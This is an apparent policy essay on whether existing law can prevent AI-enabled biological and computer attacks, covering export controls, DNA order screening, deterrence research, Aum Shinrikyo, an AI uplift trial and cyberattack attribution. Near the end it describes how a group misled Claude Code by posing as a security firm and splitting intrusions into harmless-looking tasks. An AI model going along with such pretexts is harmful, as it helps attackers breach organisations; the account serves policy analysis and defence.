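No U.S. law controls biological information as broadly as the Atomic Energy Act controls nuclear design information, but export law restricts some biological know-how and already binds AI developers. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, including proprietary information on how to produce ricin, Nipah virus or the 1918 influenza strain. The State Department's stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover agents designed or modified for military use.

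Under both sets of rules, telling a foreign national something in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Suppose a tester at an AI company in San Francisco gets a model to explain how to weaponise anthrax and shows the answer to a Canadian colleague at the next desk. The tester may have exported military information to Canada and, if so, needed permission in advance.

Export controls on sharing information with foreigners affect AI companies because many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign. The Commerce Department lets companies share much of its controlled information without a licence with people from the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The State Department has no comparable exemption for biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a first authorisation can take a month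 or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks. OpenAI complained to the White House in October 2025 that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing".

Both sets of rules exempt published information, so a model that repeats a textbook isn't a problem. Confidential test results generally aren't exempt, and a model might combine public facts into something new enough to need a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that a developer could be responsible if its public model gave controlled information to foreign users, which would be a reason to test carefully before release. They want the two departments to issue guidance and create exceptions for genuine safety tests.

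These controls fit AI badly. They can obstruct a British expert who is trying to make a model safer, but they don't stop the model from giving the same controlled information to an American who wants to hurt people. They do show that Congress and the agencies have long accepted licensing for dangerous knowledge, and that even without new laws, AI companies would still face some rules that apply before any harm occurs.

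### Screening orders for DNA

Researchers routinely order DNA and RNA, together called nucleic acids, from companies that make the molecules to match a sequence the customer sends. An attacker might use such a company to obtain parts of a pathogen that no registered laboratory would give him. Screening orders is meant to catch such attempts.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA has two stages, according to the California Senate Committee on Health's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), an analysis of a state bill. Software first compares the order with the sequences of regulated pathogens and toxins, and flags any stretch that most closely matches one of them, unless harmless organisms also have it. The company then checks whether the customer belongs to a legitimate institution and has a good reason to want the material. Under the 2024 federal framework,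 the company should also report suspicious orders and keep records. The framework set the minimum length for screening at 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, and provided for a cut to 50 in October 2026. A shorter minimum makes it harder for a buyer to avoid screening by splitting a dangerous gene into small pieces.

Screening has been voluntary for most of its history. The government issued its first guidance in 2010 as a best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), and the industry turned it into a common protocol. The members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which maintains the protocol, say they have about 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity. But the California committee cites a 2025 survey in which only 69 of more than 700 suppliers and manufacturers confirmed that they screen. In a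 test the committee also cites, researchers ordered dangerous sequences for customers of varying legitimacy, and neither consortium membership nor a company's claim to comply reliably kept the material from going to fraudulent companies or home addresses.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who works for a synthetic DNA company, explains why the industry itself wants binding rules. He says screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, while a competitor that skips it may win the sale.

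The rules became stricter in the autumn of 2026. The table shows who has to do what as of November.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Main duty | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry protocol | Consortium members, by agreement | Screen sequences and customers | None in law | In use |
| Federal policy of November 2026 | Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding | Buy only from certified suppliers | Loss of funding, ineligibility for up to five years, fraud claims | Phased in, with full force in October 2027 |
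| California's AB 1864 | Suppliers and equipment makers that produce in California or sell there | Follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly attest to it | Up to $5,000 a day, in suits by the Attorney General | Signed in September 2026; takes effect in January 2027 |
| S. 3741, a federal bill | Suppliers that sell to US customers | Screen orders and customers, and pass audits | Up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for others | Pending |

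The federal policy is the most demanding of the rules already adopted. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes its requirements. A certified supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, and keep records for at least eight years. The institute will also test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Benchtop machines, which print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. But NTI stresses that the policy covers only buyers with federal money. A privately funded laboratory or an individual may still order from a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

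In California, AB 1864 covers those buyers too. GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which turns every "should" in the 2024 framework into a requirement. The law recognizes only that version, which the White House replaced five weeks after the governor signed the bill. Californian suppliers will therefore have to follow a document that the federal government has retired, and the reduction to 50 nucleotides won't bind them until October 2027. The law relies on each company's own attestation, the same arrangement that failed in the test orders, but the Attorney General can now sue a company that attests falsely.

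Only Congress can pass a screening law that covers the whole country. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, in January 2026. It would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The penalties in the table come from PolicyRisk's bill summary, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. NTI wants Congress to merge S. 3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. Neither bill had passed by mid-November.

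Better rules won't make screening permanently reliable. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a 2025 study in *Science* in which screening software missed some proteins that researchers had redesigned with AI in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software companies released fixes before the study appeared. The 2024 framework tries to address the problem by calling for suppliers, from October 2026, to look for sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they don't resemble anything on a government list. Less than two weeks before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this.

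### Duties on people who mean no harm

This history strengthens the claim that existing law can prevent attacks. But much of the prevention comes from duties on people other than the attacker, such as laboratories, exporters and DNA suppliers, most of whom will never deal with a terrorist. Congress had already banned biological weapons when Harris ordered his plague bacteria, and it added a duty on suppliers because the ban had not been enough. If punishing bad acts were sufficient, the Select Agent Program and DNA screening would be redundant, yet few people who make the existing-law argument about AI propose to abolish either.

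A defender of existing law can answer that these rules control physical things, and that legislators should strengthen them instead of regulating AI models, as members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 argued in a 2024 letter. This is reasonable, because someone who learns from a chatbot how to make a virus still needs the material, and a check on DNA orders works whichever model he used, including one he downloaded. But anyone who argues this accepts that some new preventive rule is needed, and disagrees only about where to put it. The argument also works much better for biology than for computer attacks, where the attacker may need only a laptop and an internet connection, and has no supplier who could refuse him.

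## How punishment deters, and whom it does not

Police can stop only the plots they learn about. Criminal law has to deter the rest, and whether it does depends on what a would-be attacker wants and what he fears losing.

### Becker's model

Most economic work on deterrence starts from a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that article, assumes that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more from it than from spending his time and money on something else. Becker thought offenders had the same basic motives as everyone else but differed in what they stood to gain or lose.

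Let *Y* be what the offender gains, including any satisfaction he takes in the crime. Let *p* be the probability that a court convicts him, and *f* the punishment, expressed as the sum he would pay to avoid it. If he is indifferent to risk, and we ignore what he could have earned honestly, the crime is worth committing when

*Y* > *p* × *f*.

The right-hand side is the expected punishment. Take a thief who could steal 50,000 dollars, has a one in ten chance of conviction, and would pay 300,000 dollars to stay out of prison. His expected punishment is 30,000 dollars, so the theft pays. Doubling his chance of conviction, or imposing a sentence he thinks is twice as bad, raises the expected punishment to 60,000 dollars and deters him.

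Detectives and trials are expensive, so a government that cared only about the product of the probability of conviction (*p*) and the severity of punishment (*f*) would catch very few people and punish them severely. Becker noticed that English-speaking countries tended to do this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But *p* and *f* are interchangeable only for people who are indifferent to risk. A higher chance of conviction deters people who like risk more than a proportionate increase in the sentence does, while the reverse is true of people who avoid risk. Judges had long said that certainty of punishment mattered more than severity, and Becker concluded that, if they were right, offenders must on the whole like risk.

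### Where severity runs out

A government can't keep raising the punishment *f*, because it has nothing worse to threaten than life imprisonment or execution. Suppose an offender regards execution as equivalent to losing 10 million dollars. If he thinks he has an even chance of conviction, his expected loss is at most 5 million. He will commit a crime worth 6 million to him unless the police can raise his perceived chance of conviction above 60 per cent. If the crime is worth more than 10 million to him, even certain execution won't deter him.

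Severe punishment can also weaken deterrence below this ceiling. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, notes that if a state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, the threat of punishment gives a man who has committed the assault no further reason not to kill. A thief who will lose his hand for taking five dollars may as well take 5,000. Economists call the extra discouragement from a larger crime marginal deterrence, and a state can preserve it only by saving harsher punishments for worse crimes.

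US law has little room to increase the punishment for biological weapons, because making one can already bring a life sentence, and the death penalty is the same whether the weapon kills one person or a million. Judges can still give a shorter sentence to a plotter who stops, which gives plotters some reason to stop. By contrast, Congress could still make the maximum penalty for deliberate computer damage rise with the loss.

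Stigler was more hopeful about *p*. He thought the successful pursuit of the culprits in a few celebrated cases, such as England's Great Train Robbery, suggested that few crimes by sane people would go undetected if the state spent enough. A mass-casualty attack would certainly prompt a very large investigation, but some attackers can hide their identity or rely on a government's protection.

### What the evidence says about certainty

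Daniel Nagin, a criminologist at Carnegie Mellon University, has reviewed this research several times. In *Deterrence*, he concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more effectively than the severity of the punishment. He emphasizes arrest rather than conviction because people can lose their job, friends and reputation from an arrest alone.

Nagin thinks we can learn little from many older studies, because crime rates affect punishment as well as the other way round. He relies on five that he finds convincing. In one, a randomised trial, the threat of imminent jail made people much more likely to pay their court fines, even though their time in jail would have been short. Another examined California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that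 of a similar group who had been tried for a second serious offence but convicted of a lesser one. The researchers estimated that the extra prison time probably cost far more than the avoided crimes would have.

The other three studies found no deterrent effect. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, did not visibly reduce the city's killings. Offending in Florida barely fell when people turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment. Young men in a national survey put their risk of jail for car theft about five percentage points higher, on average, after they reached adulthood, but there was no convincing sign that they changed their behaviour.

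Nagin interprets these results as evidence of diminishing returns. For a would-be offender, a short prison term is much worse than none, but adding years to an already long sentence deters few people or nobody. The evidence on execution is weaker still. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of an earlier Nagin review, quotes the National Academy of Sciences as calling research on capital punishment "uninformative" about its effect on homicide. NSI (2024), a research consultancy, ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity as a deterrent, though Nagin notes that researchers have studied speed far less.

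The laws against biological weapons may still deter people, since the prospect of life in prison may well have kept some angry microbiologists from attacking anyone. Nagin's studies measure the effect of changing a penalty rather than of having one at all, and he points out that nobody proposes cutting the penalty for serious crime to zero. But the finding does suggest that a government wanting to reduce the remaining risk should spend its money on catching people. Andreessen could accept that, since it requires no new criminal laws. The studies are also about fines, guns and car theft, so they may not apply to attackers who are willing to die.

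### Offenders who have already given up what the law can take

Punishment deters by threatening to take something away, so it does little to deter a person who has already decided to give that thing up. For an attacker who expects to die, the loss from punishment, *f*, is close to zero, so the expected punishment is small even if the probability of being punished is high. The Palm Springs bomber died in his own explosion, so prosecutors could charge only his supplier.

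Other attackers expect to survive but want the deaths so much that no penalty would deter them. Becker's model allows for this, because *Y* includes satisfaction as well as money. A few even welcome arrest and trial. Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011 and whose manifesto recommended anthrax, surrendered to the police and used his trial to publicise his views.

### Aum Shinrikyo

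The best-documented group of this kind is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that sprayed a harmless strain of anthrax over Tokyo in 1993. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on interviews with members, some of them on death row, by a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, first taught that his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, later that only they would survive it, and eventually that they should hasten it with attacks. After a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election, he ordered his followers to acquire botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known.

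The cult hoped to bring about the end of the world, but it still took the police seriously, apparently because it feared interruption more than prison. It avoided buying its microbes from legitimate collections, presumably because investigators might have traced the purchase. Members cultured soil instead, which may be why the product was useless. In the autumn of 1990 police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a fraudulent land deal, without knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the land. Expecting a raid, its leaders dismantled their chemical and biological plants, and they did not return to biological weapons until 1992.

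In 1995, fear of the police led the cult to attack instead of deterring it. Investigators already had many leads by then. In 1989, members had murdered a lawyer who represented the families of other members, along with his wife and one-year-old son. In June 1994, the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, and the police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the injured. That November, the police found traces of sarin in soil near the cult's main compound, and a national newspaper reported the discovery on New Year's Day. They had also taken samples after the anthrax spraying but did not test them until after the subway attack. When the cult learned that a raid was coming, it released sarin on trains that ran to the government district, hoping to disrupt the police. Zanders (2016), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation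 to Terrorists*, counts thirteen dead and more than 5,500 injured in the subway attack.

Japanese courts sentenced thirteen members, including Asahara, to death, and the government hanged them all in July 2018, 23 years after the attack. The punishment could hardly have been more severe, but it came too late to affect anyone's decision in 1995.

A defender of existing law can fairly call this a failure of enforcement. Murder and the land fraud were already crimes, and Bleek thinks the lack of consequences for early offences emboldened the cult. If detectives had solved the lawyer's murder promptly, they might have prevented the later crimes. But Bleek also observes that about a dozen insiders carried out the crimes personally, and that it was hard for any of them to leave because each was already guilty of something serious. The threat of punishment had become a reason for them to stay, much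 as Stigler's argument would predict.

### Hijackers and the IRA

Most terrorists have more ordinary aims than Aum's, and researchers have tested whether the law affects them. The clearest evidence comes from aircraft hijacking, because there were hundreds of cases and governments changed the rules on known dates. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) analysed 826 attempts from 1947 to 1985. It used a hazard model to estimate how likely a new attempt was on any given day, and tested whether that likelihood fell after each policy began.

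After Cuba made hijacking a crime in October 1970, fewer hijackers tried to divert planes there. In early 1973 US airports installed metal detectors and posted police at passenger checkpoints, and attempts became less frequent. There were two attempts on flights from US airports in 1973, down from a peak of 39 in 1969. Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* estimates that without mandatory screening and the higher chance of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the eleven that occurred.

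Dugan and colleagues then separated hijackers with political, religious or similar motives from the rest, and found that the policies significantly reduced only the non-terrorist hijackings. They had expected this, since some terrorists care little about their own fate. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because terrorists made up a minority of the cases and the model could easily miss a moderate effect on them. The main policies also came within two and a half years of each other, which makes it hard to tell which of them worked.

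They also found that hijackings became more frequent after a cluster of successful ones. If mass-casualty attacks were similar, the first successful one would encourage others, and punishing the first attacker would come too late to prevent that.

Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte used the same kind of model in *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (2009). They estimated how the risk of a new republican attack changed after each of six British measures taken between 1969 and 1992, including the internment of suspects without trial. The risk fell significantly only after Operation Motorman in July 1972, when thousands of soldiers retook districts that paramilitaries controlled. Attacks increased after some of the other measures, and overall the results fitted a backlash better than deterrence.

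Internment is a poor test of ordinary criminal law, and the Irish Republican Army (IRA) could recruit from a community, unlike an isolated poisoner. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that harsher enforcement always reduces attacks.

### Threatening helpers and goals

Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva make the best case that deterrence can work on terrorists, in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006). They argue that many people in a terrorist organisation are rational, want to live and can be found, contrary to a view of terrorists that became common after the attacks of September 2001. The bomber may not fear prison, but the financier who pays for the explosives and the smuggler who moves them have homes and families to lose. If enough of these people drop out, the bomber cannot get explosives.

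They also argue that a government can deter a group by threatening its goals. A separatist movement that wants territory may hold back from attacks that would ruin its chance of a settlement. Their main example is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the southern Philippines, which they say distanced itself from foreign and more extreme groups because those ties endangered its local aims. They accept that this approach fails when a group's goals leave no room for compromise.

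This case is convincing for groups like the Moro Front and supports premise 2 of the existing-law argument. The US ban on material support threatens the helpers Trager and Zagorcheva have in mind. Deterrence works less well against the people who matter most for catastrophic misuse. Asahara wanted an apocalypse, so no government could have offered him part of what he wanted. An attacker who gets his expertise from a chatbot has one fewer helper whom the law could deter.

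### Deterrence by denial

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished threatening to punish an attack from making it likely to fail, which he called deterrence by denial. Armoured cockpit doors and vaccine stockpiles deter by denial, and so do DNA suppliers that refuse suspicious orders and AI models that refuse to explain how to weaponise a pathogen. Denial can influence a person who doesn't mind prison or death, because someone who wants to kill thousands of people still cares whether his plan works.

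A low chance of success may not deter an attacker who has nothing to lose, because a small chance is still better than none. He will choose the plan with the highest expected value to him. Say he values a pandemic at 1,000 units and a bombing at 20, and thinks the pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of working and the bomb 80 per cent. The pandemic is then worth 10 to him and the bomb 16, so he builds the bomb. If an AI system raises the pandemic's chance to 2 per cent, it is worth 20 and he chooses it instead. The example is artificial, but it shows how a small change in the odds can move someone from a terrible crime to a catastrophic one even though the legal penalties stay the same.

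Attackers do switch methods. Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in a 1993 study that metal detectors reduced hijackings but that other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Aum pursued chemical and biological weapons in parallel and relied on sarin when its biological weapons kept failing. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Aum's sarin attack on the subway killed thirteen people, far fewer than a working biological weapon might have.

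### When more people have the skill

Critics of the existing-law argument add that the law's good record may owe a lot to how few people have ever been able to make a weapon that kills thousands. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the phrase "apocalyptic residual" for people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Cities would have been destroyed even though murder would still have been illegal.

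If *N* people are capable of an attack and a fraction *r* of them are undeterred, the expected number of attackers is *N* × *r*. If one capable person in a million is undeterred, a pool of 30,000 experts yields an expected 0.03 attackers, or about a 3 per cent chance of at least one. A pool of 3 million yields an expected 3 attackers and about a 95 per cent chance of at least one, even though the law deters the same fraction of people. To bring the expected number back to 0.03, the law would have to be a hundred times more effective, leaving only one capable person in a hundred million undeterred.

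The weakest part of this calculation is that it treats *r* as fixed. Becoming a virologist takes years, and most people who finish have a career they would hate to lose, which probably makes experts less dangerous than the average person. New entrants who gain the skill quickly would skip that process, so *r* might rise with *N*. But people who want to kill may have little patience for biology, even with help. Nobody has measured *r*, and the figure of one in a million is only an illustration.

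The Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats* (2025) cites a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about fifty years, of which 36, or roughly one in 5,800, used a biological weapon. Such attacks could be rare because few terrorists are able to use biological weapons, or because most don't want to, since guns and bombs serve them well enough. If most don't want to, increasing the number of people who can would change little.

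Aum is the main evidence that skill can be the obstacle. It had millions of dollars, several years and a determined leader. The head of its biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had done doctoral work in virology, but he lacked practical experience with bacteria. Bleek blames the programme's failure partly on the group's bungling, which a more careful group might avoid. At the launch of his study, Danzig said that someone with suitable training can follow a recipe for a chemical agent, whereas growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). An AI system can easily provide recipes, but it is less obvious that it can teach that feel.

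### A trial in a real laboratory

The best test so far is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates and all with little or no laboratory experience, eight weeks in a stocked laboratory with no instructor. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI tools. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Participants used a harmless virus to work on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

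The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent in the other group, which was just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences or reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

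The study's null result is weak evidence that AI does not help, because too few participants finished for it to detect an effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the study had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the evidence from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.3 and the top of the range was 2.35.

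These figures can be applied to the scale argument, though only crudely. If AI multiplied a pool of 30,000 capable people by 1.3, the expected number of undeterred attackers would rise from 0.03 to about 0.04. At the top of the range, it would rise to 0.07. Either increase would matter given the possible damage, but both are far less than hundredfold.

The trial's success rate of 5 or 6 per cent exaggerates what novices could do on their own, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the DNA task was simpler than the real thing. In other ways the trial understates the risk. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the models date from the middle of 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also tested only novices.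 AI may give the most help to someone half-trained, like the head of Aum's biological programme, who knows enough to ask good questions and notice a bad answer.

Developers' own tests have given more worrying results, though on easier tasks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a trial in which small groups wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. But the trial tested only planning, and the people in Hong's trial had trouble with the lab work. Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards for the model because it could not rule out that they were needed. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.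 Both companies have kept extra biological safeguards on their strongest models since then. These precautions show that the companies take the possibility seriously, but they don't measure how many more people could now carry out an attack.

Computer attacks differ because the work is almost entirely text and code. An attacker needs no practical skill at growing cells, and an AI agent can carry out many of the steps for him. The trial in Boston is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the number of people able to carry out computer attacks is growing.

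## Attackers who are anonymous or protected by a state

Gary Becker's model of crime treats the chance of punishment as a single number, *p*, but it can be small for two quite different reasons. Investigators may never find out who did it, or they may know exactly who did it and have no way of getting him into a courtroom. If *i* is the probability that they identify the attacker, and *r* the probability that a court then reaches and convicts him, we have

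*p* = *i* × *r*.

Suppose a blackmailer in Ohio hides his identity well. The police have a 5 per cent chance of identifying him and an 80 per cent chance of convicting him if they do, so his risk of punishment is 4 per cent. A hacker in a foreign intelligence service might have an 80 per cent chance of being identified, because several governments have watched his unit for years, but only a 1 per cent chance of facing an American judge if he is. His risk is 0.8 per cent. If the FBI became twice as good at tracing people, the blackmailer's risk would double to 8 per cent, but even certain identification would raise the hacker's risk only to 1 per cent.

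The size of *i* also depends on what the investigators want to do next. A prosecutor has to persuade a jury beyond reasonable doubt, but a government that wants to impose sanctions only has to convince itself and perhaps its allies. Security experts use the word "attribution" to mean establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act against them.

### The anthrax letters

The American investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters shows how hard it can be to identify an attacker, even with ample funding. Someone posted the letters to two senators and several news organisations, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The notes inside had the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". According to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), investigators did not know in the early years whether they were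 looking for a foreign state, a terrorist group or one person. They considered more than 1,000 possible suspects, conducted over 10,000 interviews on six continents and spent more than 600,000 working hours on the case.

The best-known suspect, Steven Hatfill, was the wrong man. He had worked at the army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland, where he had almost unrestricted access to the Ames strain of anthrax used in the letters. He had also filled several prescriptions for the antibiotic used against inhaled anthrax, though an infection explained them. In August 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in him. Genetic tests eventually led investigators to a single flask at the laboratory, and they found that Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where it was kept. The government paid him millions of dollars in 2008 to settle a lawsuit.

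Those tests took until 2007 because scientists had to develop them for the case. The results narrowed the suspects to the few people who could have used the flask, which belonged to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the laboratory. By the summer of 2008, prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment for using a weapon of mass destruction. Ivins knew this and killed himself in July. He had always maintained his innocence, as Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan (2011) reported for ABC News.

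The FBI had asked outside scientists to check its methods, and their findings appeared in the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The committee agreed that the spores in the letters resembled those in the flask, which was consistent with the flask being their source. But the FBI had not fully explored other explanations, such as two batches of bacteria independently acquiring the same mutations, and its data did not rule out another source. The committee took no view on whether Ivins was guilty. Prosecutors also had other evidence, including the unusual hours he worked just before each mailing. It might have been enough for a jury, but the case never went to trial.

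Investigators had a great advantage because few laboratories held the Ames strain, and they could collect samples from those laboratories for comparison. An attacker who built a virus from synthetic DNA might leave no parent flask to find. The DNA supplier's order records could help trace the virus instead, if the supplier kept them. Sequencing is also much faster now than in 2001. The committee's vice-chair, David Relman, said that newer methods could have strengthened or weakened the link to the flask.

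### Arrest rates for computer crime

*To Catch a Hacker*, a 2018 paper by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues for the think tank Third Way, is the most widely quoted source of estimates for computer crime. It estimated that federal, state and local police made between 871 and 927 arrests for computer crime in 2016. The FBI received 298,728 complaints of internet crime that year, so arrests amounted to about 0.3 per cent of complaints. Assuming that only one victim in six reports the crime, the paper put the true rate nearer 0.05 per cent. By comparison, US police cleared about 18 per cent of property crimes and 46 per cent of violent crimes in 2016.

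The 0.3 per cent figure is a rough ratio, because many of the complaints were about fraud while most of the arrests were for hacking, and one arrest can resolve hundreds of complaints. It is also old, and there seems to be no newer American figure. Complaints passed one million in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*, so arrests would have had to more than triple to keep the ratio the same. The FBI's *Reported Crimes in Cyberspace, NIBRS 2024* (2026) counts 155,698 incidents known to the police but doesn't give the number of arrests.

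Britain publishes better figures. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* lists 55,576 recorded offences under the Computer Misuse Act in the year to March 2025 and 61 charges or summonses, or about 0.11 per cent. Some of the charges relate to offences from earlier years, and the previous year's figure was 0.36 per cent. The same data give a crude estimate of both factors. Police had identified a suspect in roughly 1,000 of the cases they closed, so *i* was about 2 per cent, and they charged about 6 per cent of those suspects. Nearly all the other cases with a suspect failed because the evidence was too weak or the victim wouldn't support a prosecution.

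The *Bundeslagebild Cybercrime* for 2025, published by Germany's federal police (BKA), counts 126,034 cases in which the offender acted from inside the country. Police identified at least one suspect in 31.4 per cent of them, but in only 2.0 per cent of the 207,888 cases in which the offender was abroad or his location was unknown. The rate across both groups is about 13 per cent. It would be lower if it included unreported crimes, since Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, found that only a quarter of victims report the crime to the police.

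Borders don't explain the whole gap, because the second group includes cases where police don't know where the offender is. But the BKA says that legal obstacles and uncooperative foreign authorities make it harder to identify suspects as well as to prosecute them. A government that won't hand over a hacker is also unlikely to hand over the server records that would identify him.

These rates describe ordinary crime, on which the police spend little per case. They would try much harder after an attack that blacked out a region. The US government publicly blamed North Korea for the WannaCry malware of May 2017 within about seven months, and Russia for the more destructive NotPetya attack of June 2017 within about eight. For a catastrophic computer attack by a known group, *i* might be quite high. It would be lower for a newcomer whose methods nobody has seen before, and AI may produce more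 such newcomers.

### Whether AI hides the attacker

In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a spying campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. The operators told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

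Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for about ten days. It closed accounts as it found them, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group responsible, but the Chinese embassy in Washington denied this. Anthropic named no individuals, and no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone.

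The case supports the view that AI can make attacks easier to trace. Investigators usually have to reconstruct a break-in from evidence left on the victim's machines, but here a company had a record of the instructions the attackers typed. Those records helped Anthropic see what the group was doing and whom it had targeted, but they weren't enough to establish that the operators worked for Beijing. Anthropic published little of its evidence for that claim, and several security researchers complained that outsiders couldn't check it.

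Other features of AI make attribution harder. Analysts often recognise a hacking group by its home-made tools, working hours or mistakes in English. GTG-1002 relied mainly on tools that anyone can download, an AI agent can work at any hour, and a chatbot can correct the English. An attacker who uses a downloaded model leaves no log with any company. He can also use a company's model through a stolen account, so the log points to somebody else.

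No figures yet show which effect is larger. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports that the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025 and received more than 22,000. But victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and the count doesn't show how many cases the police solved. The firm also cites an IBM finding that only 40 per cent of ransomware victims involved the police last year, down from 53 per cent in 2024. Logs are little help in solving crimes that the police never hear about. They also disappear if nobody has to keep them, which is one reason why SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps to make harms traceable.

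### Indictments without trials

Even after investigators identify a suspect, they still have to get him into custody. The United States has no extradition treaty with dozens of countries, including Russia and China, according to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. Russia's constitution also forbids the government to extradite its own citizens. A state hacker works for the same government that would have to arrest him.

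In 2014, American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking US companies, the first case of its kind against a foreign state's hackers. In 2020, they charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya, which the White House had estimated caused about ten billion dollars in damage, and other attacks. None of the eleven officers has stood trial.

Criminals with no official post can get much the same protection. Prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev in 2024 with running LockBit, a ransomware group that took more than 500 million dollars from over 2,500 victims. TechTarget says he is believed to be in Russia. Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the group Evil Corp, is thought to be in Moscow, and a five-million-dollar reward has been on offer for him since 2019. The hackers who go to prison are mostly lower-ranking, and live in or travel to countries that cooperate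 with the United States. Georgia, for example, extradited Deniss Zolotarjovs, a negotiator for several ransomware gangs, and an American court sentenced him to eight and a half years in May 2026.

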